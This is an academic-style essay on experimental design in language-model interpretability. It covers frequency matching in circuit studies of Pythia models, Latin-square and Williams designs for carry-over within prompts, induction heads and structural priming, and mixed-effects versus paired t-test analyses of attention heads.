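Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether a model uses different components for rare and common words. They studied circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to perform a task. The components here are attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main part of a transformer layer).

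They took the 26,863 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary that are whole words in unaccented letters, counted them in the Pile, and divided them into frequency bands. The most frequent words in each band were about 3.5 times as common as the least frequent. They then kept only lower-case words and sampled 703 from each of four bands so that all four had the same distribution of lengths. A fifth band, for the rarest words, had only 97 lower-case words, and they analysed it separately without matching its lengths. A control condition drew words from all four matched bands in proportion to frequency.

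The task was to continue a repeated sequence. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other random words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. All the words in a prompt came from the same frequency band. Predicting the target doesn't require knowing what the words mean, so frequency could vary without changing the task. The four larger models predicted the target at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest did so 30% of the time in the lowest matched band and 67% in the highest.

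An algorithm called ACDC then found the circuits. For each connection between components, it substitutes the signal from a corrupted sequence, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If the output barely changes, it removes the connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, with new words each time, which produced 75 circuits. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the total number of distinct connections across both. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

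| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band in all five models, and the confidence intervals for the gap exclude zero. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also slightly larger. Most of the mismatch between circuits for rare and common words has nothing to do with frequency, though a researcher who ran ACDC once on each set could easily conclude that the model processes them differently. In the largest model, matching the frequencies would have raised the overlap by only about 0.02, to the 0.385 found between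 two circuits from the same band.

A circuit from one band was also almost as accurate on the other bands as on its own. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the full circuits had beyond a smaller universal core. Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the activations at the final position with those from a sequence in another band. In these models, the prediction then followed the other sequence at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band gave almost the same result. The swaps worked best in the later layers, where the model may already have found the target, so they are better evidence that the answer has a common format across bands than that the model finds it in the same way.

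To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The models had to copy from the sequence after one cue and answer from a memorized table after another. In six of the ten models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In these six, circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.211, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The researchers therefore concluded that the frequency bands share a mechanism and that ACDC finds one of many interchangeable versions of it.

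The main measure of transfer compares how much a band's specific connections add to a universal core on their own band and on other bands. The benefit on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on their own. The paper defines specific connections as those found in only one condition, but in all five models the reported gains equal the entire difference between the core and the full circuit. This suggests that the calculation included every connection outside the core. If so, the figures show that whole circuits transfer, which is a less specific result.

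Transfer was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower bands scored 92.1% on the two higher bands, but circuits from the higher bands scored 71.7% on the lower ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the connections in the others. A replication on subject–verb agreement supports their explanation. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

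Connections helped their own band slightly more than other bands, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy, a significant advantage in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to replacing signals with corrupted ones, because it was not significant when they used average signals instead. But with average signals, the advantage in the three largest models was 0.05 to 0.07, more than twice as large as with corrupted signals, so the lack of significance does not show that it disappeared. In discussing the agreement task, Bayat Makou and colleagues note that a result can be significant with one kind of replacement and not with another without the two being in conflict. Setting signals to zero nearly eliminated the advantage, but it also nearly eliminated the larger models' accuracy. A small effect of frequency on the mechanism therefore remains possible.

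Frequency had a clearer effect on timing. Bayat Makou and colleagues read out a provisional prediction after each layer and found that the prediction settled on the final answer after 78% to 90% of the layers for rare words and 61% to 72% for common ones. Measurements at a single layer could therefore differ between rare and common words even if the model eventually processes them the same way, which is a reason to match on frequency when studying one head.

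### Where word knowledge matters

Copying a sequence requires no knowledge of particular words, so word frequency may matter little for this task. White and Arase's benchmark suggests this, although it tests models' grammaticality judgments rather than their attention heads. It contains 67 types of sentence pair, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, in versions with different word frequencies. The accuracy of seven models was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words (Zipf 1.2 to 2.2) than with common ones (3.5 to 5.5). On one type of passive sentence, however, accuracy fell by an average of 14 points across six models. Rejecting "All fitters are toiled by most laymen" requires knowledge of a particular word, since "toil" takes no object. Human judges also made more errors on the rare-word versions of the types that were harder for models, so some of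 the loss may come from the sentences themselves.

A head that detects plausible verb–noun pairs, like the ones Ryu looked for, would depend on this kind of word-specific knowledge. The small frequency effects in the copying task are therefore weak evidence that frequency would have little effect in a study of plausibility.

### Frequency of the pair

Matching each word's frequency leaves the frequency of the combination free to vary. Linguists often measure the association between a noun $n$ and a verb $v$ by comparing how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

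$$A(n, v) = \log\frac{P(n, v)}{P(n)\,P(v)}$$

Frequency matching equalizes the probability of the noun, $P(n)$, between conditions, but not its joint probability with the verb, $P(n, v)$. Suppose two nouns each occur 10,000 times in a corpus, one 200 times with "shattered" and the other twice. The nouns are matched on frequency, but their associations with the verb differ by log 100, or 4.6. Changing the frequency of single words also tends to change the frequency of word pairs. In White and Arase's common-word sentences, 17.7% of the grammatically linked word pairs never occurred in a large corpus of American English, compared with 86.3% in the rarest sentences.

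In *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the effect of co-occurrence from rankings of attention heads. They ranked the 144 heads of BERT-base, and the heads of a similar model, RoBERTa-base, by how well each links related words, such as a verb and its subject. One method took one word of the pair and picked the word with the highest attention weight to it. Another hid one word of the pair and picked the word whose attention distribution changed most. Each method also had a version that accounted for the length of the value vectors. A head scored a success if the correct word was among its top three choices.

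Their two control tasks identify heads that link words for the wrong reason:

- Random word substitution changes one word into another part of speech, for example "introduced" into "introduction" in "members of the committee introduced legislation". The sentence becomes ungrammatical but keeps nearly the same vocabulary.
- Random label matching pairs a word with an unrelated word in the same sentence and labels the two as related.

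Ma and colleagues gave less weight to heads that scored well on these controls. They tested this on versions of the original sentences in which they had replaced words so that the related words occurred together fewer than five times in English Wikipedia. The success rate of the five best heads on these rare pairs rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points in BERT and 4.1 in RoBERTa. In BERT, the gain was 3.8 points for plain attention weights and 18.5 for one of the methods that used vector length.

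The controls removed only part of the problem. Before the correction, the best BERT heads by attention weight succeeded on 54% of the real sentences and 68% of the ungrammatical ones. Afterwards, the figures were 55% and 53%, so the heads still linked the two words almost as often when the grammatical relation was gone. They may have been responding to co-occurrence, but the control cannot separate that from the effects of meaning or position, because "members" and "introduction" are also related in meaning and stand in the same places as before.

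The controls made the head rankings more consistent. Without them, the correlation between a ranking based on attention and one based on hiding words never exceeded 0.38 in BERT or 0.49 in RoBERTa. With them, on the likeliest reading of the published figures, correlations between methods rose by between 0.10 and 0.79 in BERT and between 0.14 and 0.53 in RoBERTa. Ma and colleagues also divided the sentences by length, by number of clauses and by the distance between the related words. Without the controls, the head rankings from these subsets correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with one another and with the ranking from the full set, so which heads appeared to encode grammar depended heavily on the choice of sentences. With both controls, the correlations were 0.75 to 0.96. Part of this gain may be automatic, since marking down the same heads in two rankings makes them more alike. Both models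 are also small and have no causal mask, so the figures may not apply to models that generate text.

### The words that remain

Bayat Makou and colleagues started with 26,863 words and kept 2,812, about a tenth, in their four matched bands. For the agreement task they could match only three bands, because the rarest band had no suitable nouns and the most common one had too few nouns of the right lengths. White and Arase could not always find enough rare verbs for constructions with special requirements, so they used verbs of the nearest available frequency.

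Matching on length also leaves an unrepresentative sample of words. Common English words tend to be short and rare ones long, so matching tends to keep the longer common words and the shorter rare ones. In an attention-head study, the requirement that every word be a single token removes many rare words before matching begins. A head that responds equally to the rare and common words in such a sample may still respond differently to "zither" if the tokenizer splits it, or to any word too rare to have a match.

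## When does a Latin square matter for a language model?

Crossing and matching determine which sentences an experimenter writes. A Latin square then assigns those sentences to participants so that nobody reads two versions of the same sentence, because remembering one version could affect how they read another.

### Building the lists

The crossed item with "plate", "letter", "shattered" and "tore" has four versions. Call them W (plate, shattered), X (letter, shattered), Y (plate, tore) and Z (letter, tore). The lists for the first four items are:

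| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | W | X | Y | Z |
| List 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| List 3 | Y | Z | W | X |
| List 4 | Z | W | X | Y |

Each row starts one letter later than the row above it. The pattern repeats from item 5, so with 40 items every list has ten sentences in each condition. The same scheme works for larger designs. *EMTeC* (2024), an eye-tracking study, used 14 lists for 42 items in 14 conditions, so each participant saw three items per condition.

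### One sentence at a time

If a researcher runs each sentence separately through a model with fixed weights, starting from an empty context, a head's raw scores depend only on the weights and the tokens of that sentence. Running one version of an item has no effect on the others, so the researcher can run all four versions of every item. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT many trials in one session and split the items into lists, but they ran Vicuna one trial at a time and needed no lists.

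With 40 items and four conditions, one list gives 40 observations and full crossing gives 160. Full crossing includes all four versions of each item, so the researcher can calculate the double difference $D$ = W − X − Y + Z within every item. With a single list, which has only one version of each item, the researcher can estimate $D$ only by comparing averages over different items.

To see how much this matters, write the head's measurement for item $i$ in condition $c$ as

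$$y_{ic} = m_c + u_i + e_{ic}$$

where $m_c$ is the condition's mean, $u_i$ is the part that all versions of the item share, and $e_{ic}$ is the remaining variation. Within an item, $u_i$ cancels from the double difference. If $u$ and $e$ have variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the variance of the estimated $D$ is

$$\text{one list: } \frac{4(\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2)}{10} \qquad \text{full crossing: } \frac{4\sigma_e^2}{40}$$

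With $\sigma_u^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 0.25$, the standard error is 0.71 for one list and 0.16 for full crossing. The 160 observations still come from only 40 items, which matters for generalizing to other sentences. Running all four lists and pooling them gives the same 160 sentences, so dividing them into lists achieves nothing.

### Carry-over inside a prompt

This reasoning fails when several items share a prompt. The causal mask hides only later tokens, so every token of the second item can attend to the whole of the first. One design in *MacBehaviour* (2024), a paper on software for running behavioural experiments on language models, keeps earlier trials and the model's replies as context for later trials. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) notes in its reporting checklist that chat services that remember previous conversations can cause similar spillover.

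Induction heads are one way carry-over can happen. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a circuit of two heads, in different layers, that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose token B followed token A earlier in the prompt, and A now appears again. A 1-back head has already copied information about A into the vector of B. At the second A, the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next.

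If versions W and X of the "shattered" item share a prompt, the words "the butler with the cup accidentally" occur twice. At the second "accidentally", an induction head would attend to the first "shattered" and make the same verb more probable, lowering its surprisal in the second sentence. The effect of an implausible object would then look too small if the implausible version came second and too large if it came first. Attention weights could also be distorted, because any attention from the second "shattered" to the earlier sentence leaves less for its own object.

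Experiments on small and mid-sized models support a role for induction heads in repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but performed far worse than before. Zeroing an equal number of other heads had little effect. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) reports that induction heads in Llama-2-7B attended to a repeated country name most strongly when the names came in the same order both times. However, an analysis of attention heads in *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) suggests that more than one mechanism sustains repetition.

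A Latin square keeps the versions of an item in separate prompts, which prevents most of this word-for-word repetition but not carry-over between different items. Cai and colleagues found that ChatGPT responded to the word "post" with a job-related associate more often if it had earlier read a sentence about a post in an accountancy firm. Over all such words, the proportion of associates related to the sentence's meaning was 0.53 when ChatGPT had read the sentence and 0.33 when it hadn't. In a study of "lamb", an earlier item about meat could similarly affect a later one about the animal.

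Sentence structure carries over too, an effect that psycholinguists call structural priming. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, measured it in GPT-2 and related models as

$$\log P(T_X \mid P_X) - \log P(T_X \mid P_Y)$$

Here $T_X$ is a target sentence with structure X, $P_X$ is an earlier sentence (the prime) with the same structure, and $P_Y$ expresses the content of $P_X$ in a different structure. For the target "The professor sent the tea to the band", $P_X$ might be "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and $P_Y$ "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". In the main experiment, primes and targets shared no nouns or verbs. In GPT2-large, the matching prime made the target more probable in 60.5% of comparisons for active sentences and 81.0% for passives, and the rates for the two structures in the pilot example fell between these.

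Sinclair and colleagues also tested implausible primes, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate". With these primes, the priming effect turned negative for two of the four structures and weakened for the other two. In a study of plausibility, how an item affects the next one may thus depend on its condition. Priming was also stronger when the prime was closer to the target, and it grew as the number of matching primes rose from one to five. However, they compared each longer series with a single mismatched prime, so some of that growth may come from the longer context.

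*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) found stronger priming when the prime contained rarer elements, which is another reason to match items on frequency. The evidence is weaker for text that models generate themselves. In the hand-annotated sample of *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026), three models produced more sentences like "gave a bone to the dog" after an unrelated sentence of that form than without context. They did not produce significantly more than after a prime with some other structure, and no comparison for "gave the dog a bone" was reliable. All these priming studies measured the models' output, so they show that context matters but not how much it changes any one head's attention.

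The order of items in a shared prompt can also be a confound. In *AMEL* (2026), three models judged a series of items in one conversation. When the clearly positive items came first and the clearly negative ones last, the probability of answering "no" rose from 0.07 at the third position to 1.0 by the fourteenth. Carry-over could explain the rise, but so could the items themselves, since the clearly negative ones began at position 14. When the types were interleaved, the probability did not drift significantly (rank correlation −0.25, p = .28), although a weak drift remains possible.

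### Slots and neighbours

If the four items in the table appear in one prompt, always in the same order, each condition occupies each slot once across the four lists. If surprisal is 0.5 bits lower in the last slot than elsewhere, each condition's total falls by the same amount, so the differences between conditions don't change.

The table does not balance which condition comes before which. Version X follows W in three of the lists and never follows Y or Z, so any carry-over from W affects X more than the others. A Williams design fixes this by choosing the rows differently:

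| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | W | X | Z | Y |
| Prompt 2 | X | Y | W | Z |
| Prompt 3 | Y | Z | X | W |
| Prompt 4 | Z | W | Y | X |

Each condition now comes immediately before every other condition exactly once. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* calls this balance for first-order carry-over. Williams showed in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* that balance requires as many sequences as conditions when the number of conditions is even, and twice as many when it is odd. The design balances only immediate predecessors, but an induction head can attend to a match much further back.

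Neither design handles an effect whose size depends on the slot. If an implausible object adds 2.0 bits of surprisal in the first slot, 1.5 in the second, 1.0 in the third and 0.5 in the fourth, rotation gives an average of 1.25 bits, which is wrong for every slot. BYU-Idaho's *Latin Square* explains that one square also has too few observations to estimate such an interaction. Each item also stays in the same slot, so the effect of the third item can't be separated from the effect of the third slot.

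A researcher with a small model can avoid these problems by running every arrangement. Four items with four versions each can appear in 24 orders and 256 combinations of versions, which makes 6,144 prompts. With ten such items the number is nearly four trillion, so rotation or random sampling becomes necessary. Using one item per prompt is simpler, unless the study is about carry-over.

### Order within a sentence

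Separate runs don't remove order effects within a sentence. In a standard test in attention-head research, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. A head that attends from the final "to" to whichever name came first would look like a head that finds the indirect object.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used each of its 15 templates in two name orders. The ABBA order begins "When Mary and John", and the BABA order begins "When John and Mary", with John as the giver in both. When the two orders are equally common, a head that always attends to the first name attends to the correct name only half the time.

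The order of the names matters to the mechanism that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Some heads steer later heads away from the repeated name, using information about both the name itself and the position of its first mention. Wang and colleagues measured the model's preference as the correct name's logit minus the other name's (a logit is a token's score before the model converts it to a probability). This difference was normally 3.55. When they replaced these heads' output with output that carried the opposite position but the original name, it fell to −0.99, meaning the model favoured the wrong name. With the opposite name but the original position, it fell only to 1.77.

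Averaging over the two name orders removes a simple preference for the first name, but it can combine two different mechanisms. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depended more on small changes in wording. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reported subtle differences between the two orders, in circuits that otherwise agreed well with those of Wang and colleagues. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats the orders as separate datasets because its method tracks positions, which the names swap from one order to the other. Researchers should therefore report results for each order as well as the average.

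The assignment of names to roles also needs balancing. Wang and colleagues drew names at random from a list of 100, which balances the roles only on average. Using each pair of names in both orders and both roles would balance them exactly, but would require four sentences per pair. The order of answer options in a multiple-choice prompt needs balancing too. *The Order Effect* (2025) shuffles the four options at random for 14,042 questions. Rotating them instead would put the correct answer in each position once for every question.

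### Updated models and human readers

Order matters even across separate runs if the researcher updates the model's weights between items. In *A Neural Model of Adaptation in Reading*, van Schijndel and Linzen (2018) updated the weights of an LSTM, a network without transformer-style attention heads, after every sentence. Some sentences had a misleading beginning, such as "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid". The extra surprisal at the word that revealed the structure ("conducted") fell as the model processed more of these sentences. If all the sentences in one condition had come last, they would have seemed easier for that reason alone. Van Schijndel and Linzen used random orders. Restoring the original weights before each sentence would remove the problem, but also the adaptation they wanted to study.

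Comparing a model with human readers is also difficult because people remember earlier items when they read new ones. One solution is to give each participant only one item per experiment. *HLB* (2024) did this in each of ten experiments, and *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gave each participant a single experimental sentence. Another solution is to give the model a similar history. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) kept earlier questions and answers in the model's prompt.

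A model given the same list as a person does not remember it the same way. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, found that GPT-2's next-word predictions closely matched people's when a passage first appeared but diverged when it was repeated. They traced the divergence to specific attention heads in a middle layer. When they made those heads favour recent tokens, the model's predictions became much more like people's.

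## What does a mixed-effects analysis add when the model is deterministic?

A language model with fixed weights is deterministic, so repeated runs of a sentence give the same attention weights, apart from rounding differences. People read a sentence at a different speed each time, and psycholinguists use statistics partly to separate an effect from this trial-to-trial noise. A single head has no such noise, so any difference it shows between two sets of sentences is exact. But the difference might not appear with other sentences or in other models. Mixed-effects analysis addresses this uncertainty by treating the sentences and models in a study as samples.

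### Two researchers, opposite results

The psychologist Herbert Clark (1973) made the case for treating words as a sample in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell his main example, which he took from Coleman (1964), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*. In the example, people perform some task, such as spelling, equally well on nouns and verbs, but one researcher believes they do better on nouns and another believes they do better on verbs. Each tests a group of participants on a random set of words and finds a significant effect in the expected direction. In the version given by Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025) in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, each researcher uses 20 words and treats them as if they were the whole language.

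Both results can be significant even if nouns and verbs take the same time to type on average. Suppose typing time varies from word to word with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. The difference between the averages of 20 random nouns and 20 random verbs then has a standard deviation of 50 × √(2/20), or about 16 milliseconds. A gap of that size is real for those 40 words, so it becomes significant with enough participants, and new participants who type the same words will show it again.

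The mistake is even easier to make with an attention head. Anyone who runs the same sentences through the same model will get the same difference to several decimal places, but this replication is not evidence that the difference holds for other sentences.

### From two tests to one model

Psycholinguists first responded by running two tests. The by-participants test, F1, averages over items and asks whether the effect would hold for new participants. The by-items test, F2, averages over participants and asks whether it would hold for new items. Clark also proposed a stricter statistic that combines them:

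$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

If F1 is 6 and F2 is 5, both are significant in an experiment of ordinary size, but min F′ is only 2.7, which is not significant. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, recount that many researchers thought min F′ too strict, and that the usual convention became requiring significance in both F1 and F2. In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that F1 or F2 alone produced at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases, but that min F′ was very conservative when the items varied little.

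Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, replaced the two tests with a single regression. Participants and items are crossed when every participant responds to every item. They are nested when each unit belongs to only one group, as pupils belong to one school. The paper's constructed example has three participants, three items, and a short or long interval between a first word and the word that participants respond to, which makes 18 response times. One of these is 475 milliseconds, and it breaks down as follows:

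| Component | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Average with the long interval | 522.2 |
| Effect of the short interval | −19.0 |
| This participant's general speed | −26.2 |
| This participant's smaller benefit from the short interval | +11.0 |
| This item's general ease | −28.3 |
| Residual | +15.4 |

The adjustments for general speed and ease are random intercepts, which shift both conditions equally. The adjustment of 11 milliseconds is a random slope, which changes the size of the effect for one participant. The regression estimates how much these adjustments vary in the population, because a new experiment would use different participants and items.

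Baayen and colleagues used the data to decide which random effects to include. In their example, adding random slopes for participants did not significantly improve the model's fit (p = .23), even though they had built such slopes into the data, because eighteen observations were too few to detect them. Barr and colleagues argued that the design should determine the random effects when a researcher is testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. Their maximal structure includes every random slope that the design allows. In their simulations, models with only random intercepts could produce very high rates of false positives when the effect varied between participants or items, while maximal models kept surprisingly good power even when the effect did not vary.

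*Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) replied that maximal random-effects structures can reduce power. A small experiment provides little information about each slope variance, and allowing for variation that hardly exists can hide a real effect. The size of the loss depends on how much the effect varies, which researchers rarely know beforehand.

### Do counterbalanced items need their own analysis?

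In *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) objected that much of this statistical analysis was unnecessary. Schuurman (2011) summarizes their advice in seminar slides on the debate: F1 is enough after careful matching or counterbalancing, min F′ should be calculated otherwise, and requiring both F1 and F2 is never justified.

The objection holds for random intercepts, which cancel when every item appears in both conditions, but random slopes do not cancel. A hypothetical experiment on attention heads shows how much this can matter.

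Suppose nine training runs of one model, called seeds, take the place of participants. The seeds differ in their random initialization, and each processes 20 items in both conditions. The condition has no effect on average, but its effect varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.4. All nine seeds share this pattern because they learned from the same text. Each seed's difference between conditions on an item also has residual variation, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

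A test over seeds alone detects only the variation on which the seeds disagree, so it estimates the variance of the average effect as

$$\frac{0.3^2}{20 \times 9} = 0.0005$$

Across studies with new items, the actual variance is

$$\frac{0.4^2}{20} + 0.0005 = 0.0085$$

The actual variance is 17 times the estimate. The test would report a significant effect in about 59% of such studies instead of 5%, even though the items are perfectly counterbalanced. If the effect were the same for every item, the rate would be 5% and F1 would be enough. Counterbalancing therefore makes an item analysis unnecessary only when the effect does not vary between items, and checking that requires an item analysis.

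Matching offers less protection because it does not fully remove even the intercepts. If frequency and length explain 40% of the variation among words, matching on them leaves the other 60%.

*A Further Look at the "Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"* (2003) discusses counterbalanced designs in which only some of the items show the effect. Suppose 5 of 20 items show an effect of 2 and the other 15 show none. The average effect is 0.5, and a test over items is still significant (t = 2.52, p = .02). In a human experiment, noise would make it hard to tell which items are responsible. With a single head, each item's effect is exact, so the researcher can list them.

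### The mixed model for one head

Let $y_{ic}$ be a head's measurement for item $i$ in condition $c$, such as the log ratio of the cue's attention weight to that of a reference token. Code the implausible condition as $x_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the plausible one as $x_c = +\tfrac{1}{2}$. The maximal model is then

$$y_{ic} = \beta_0 + u_i + (\beta_1 + v_i)\,x_c + e_{ic}$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the average effect of plausibility, $u_i$ is the item's random intercept, $v_i$ is its random slope, and $e_{ic}$ is the residual. Their variances are $\sigma_u^2$, $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. Subtracting one condition from the other within each item removes the intercept:

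$$d_i = \beta_1 + v_i + (e_{i,\text{plausible}} - e_{i,\text{implausible}}), \qquad \text{Var}(d_i) = \sigma_v^2 + 2\sigma_e^2$$

There is only one difference per item, so the data determine the sum $\sigma_v^2 + 2\sigma_e^2$ but not its parts. If the differences have a variance of 0.5, the slopes could have a variance of 0.5 with no residual variance, or the residual could have a variance of 0.25 with no slope variance. In a human experiment, having more participants read the same sentence would help separate the two, but running the sentence through a deterministic model again gives the same number. By default, lme4, the software Baayen and colleagues used, gives an error when asked to fit the maximal mixed-effects model to such data, because that model would have as many random effects as observations.

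Testing the average effect requires only the sum. With $n$ items, $\bar d$ as the average difference and $s_d$ as the standard deviation of the differences, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

This is the ordinary paired t-test over items, with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom. A mixed model with only random intercepts gives the same result (unless it estimates the intercept variance as zero), because the variation in slopes becomes part of the residual. The mixed model therefore adds nothing to the t-test, and this design avoids the false positives that Barr and colleagues found with intercept-only models.

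Suppose six items give differences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2. Their mean is 0.4, and a t-test gives t = 2.51 with 5 degrees of freedom (p = .054). If a researcher ran every sentence ten times and entered all 60 differences as independent, t would rise to 8.6, although the extra runs contain no new information.

The same reasoning applies to the crossed items with "plate", "letter", "shattered" and "tore". Each item gives one double difference $D$, and the researcher tests whether the average $D$ differs from zero.

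### Weights close to zero

A t-test on attention weights is often a poor choice because the weights are bounded, and in many heads most of them lie close to 0 while a few are large. Suppose the cue's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.02 in nine items and falls from 0.90 to 0.10 in a tenth. The average change is −0.07, almost entirely because of the tenth item.

One alternative is the log odds, which compare the cue's weight with the total weight of all the other tokens:

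$$\log\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \alpha_{ij}} = s_{ij} - \log\sum_{n \le i,\; n \ne j} e^{s_{in}}$$

This quantity has no upper or lower limit. In the example it rises by 0.19 on average, while the weights fall on average. It still depends on the other words in the sentence, a dependence that the log ratio to a single reference token avoids.

Neither average is significant here, because the tenth item also makes the spread very large. Counting items, as Ryu's accuracy measure does, gives nine increases out of ten (p = .02). The three analyses measure the total attention that moved, the average proportional change and the number of items that changed in a given direction, so a researcher who picks one after seeing the results can often get the answer they hoped for.

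When the differences are skewed and there are few items, a permutation test can replace the t-test. It reverses the signs of the differences in every combination and counts how often the average is at least as extreme as the observed one. For the six differences above, this happens in 6 of 64 combinations, so p = .094. The test assumes that positive and negative differences would be equally likely if there were no effect. With five items, the lowest possible p-value is 2/32, or .06, so even five large differences in the same direction would not be significant.

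### Several sentences for each word

The mixed model becomes more useful when the data are nested. RAW-C, the dataset behind Rivière and Trott's study of words like "lamb", has 336 sentences grouped under 84 ambiguous nouns, with two sentences for each of a noun's two senses. If a head attends unusually strongly from "lamb" to its cue in one sentence, it will probably do so in the other three.

The correlation between sentences that share a noun is the proportion of the total variance that comes from nouns. With a correlation of $\rho$ and $m$ sentences per noun, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent sentences by a factor called the design effect:

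$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If we assume a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 336 sentences provide as much information as about 177 independent ones (336/1.9). An analysis that ignores the grouping underestimates the standard error by a factor of √1.9, or about 1.38.

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective number of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 336 |
| .3 | 1.9 | 177 |
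| .6 | 2.8 | 120 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 84 |

These figures apply to a head's average attention to the cue, or to a comparison between different nouns, such as concrete and abstract ones. When the comparison is between two senses of the same noun, the noun's general tendency cancels out. With the same correlation of .3, the variance of this comparison is 0.7 times what 336 independent sentences would give, which makes the sample equivalent to 480 independent sentences. Ignoring the grouping would therefore overstate the uncertainty in this comparison.

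But the difference between senses may vary from noun to noun. If the variance of these by-noun slopes is half the total variance of the sentences, the factor rises from 0.7 to 1.2 and the effective number falls to 280. An intercept-only model would leave out this variation and overstate the evidence, so the dispute over maximal structures matters in practice here, unlike in the single-output design. Because there are two sentences per sense, researchers can also estimate the slopes separately from the residual, and so measure how consistently the head treats different nouns.

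If every noun keeps all four sentences, a t-test gives the same answer as the mixed model for the average effect. For each noun, the researcher averages the two sentences for each sense and subtracts one average from the other, then runs the test on the 84 differences. The mixed model is better when some nouns have fewer sentences, for example because the researcher dropped those whose cue the tokenizer splits. It can also include properties of individual sentences, such as the frequency of the cue.

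### Words crossed with templates

Experimenters often build prompts by putting many words into the same template, as Wang and colleagues did with names in their test of indirect objects. If every pair of names appears in every template, names and templates are crossed. With $W$ name pairs and $T$ templates, the variance of the estimated average effect is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{WT}$$

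where $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_t^2$ describe how much the effect varies between name pairs and between templates, and $\sigma_e^2$ describes what is specific to a particular combination. Suppose all three are 0.25. Two studies with 500 prompts each can then differ greatly in precision:

| Design | Actual standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 name pairs in one template | 0.50 |
| 20 name pairs in 25 templates | 0.15 |

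A researcher with one template would not notice the problem, because the template affects all 500 prompts in the same way and so does not add to the spread among them. The usual formula then gives a standard error of only 0.03, which is correct for a claim about new names in this template but far too small for a claim about how the head treats indirect objects in general. A mixed model cannot fix this, because a single template provides no information about how templates vary. Wang and colleagues' 15 templates allow an estimate of that variation, though only for the kinds of template that researchers tend to write.

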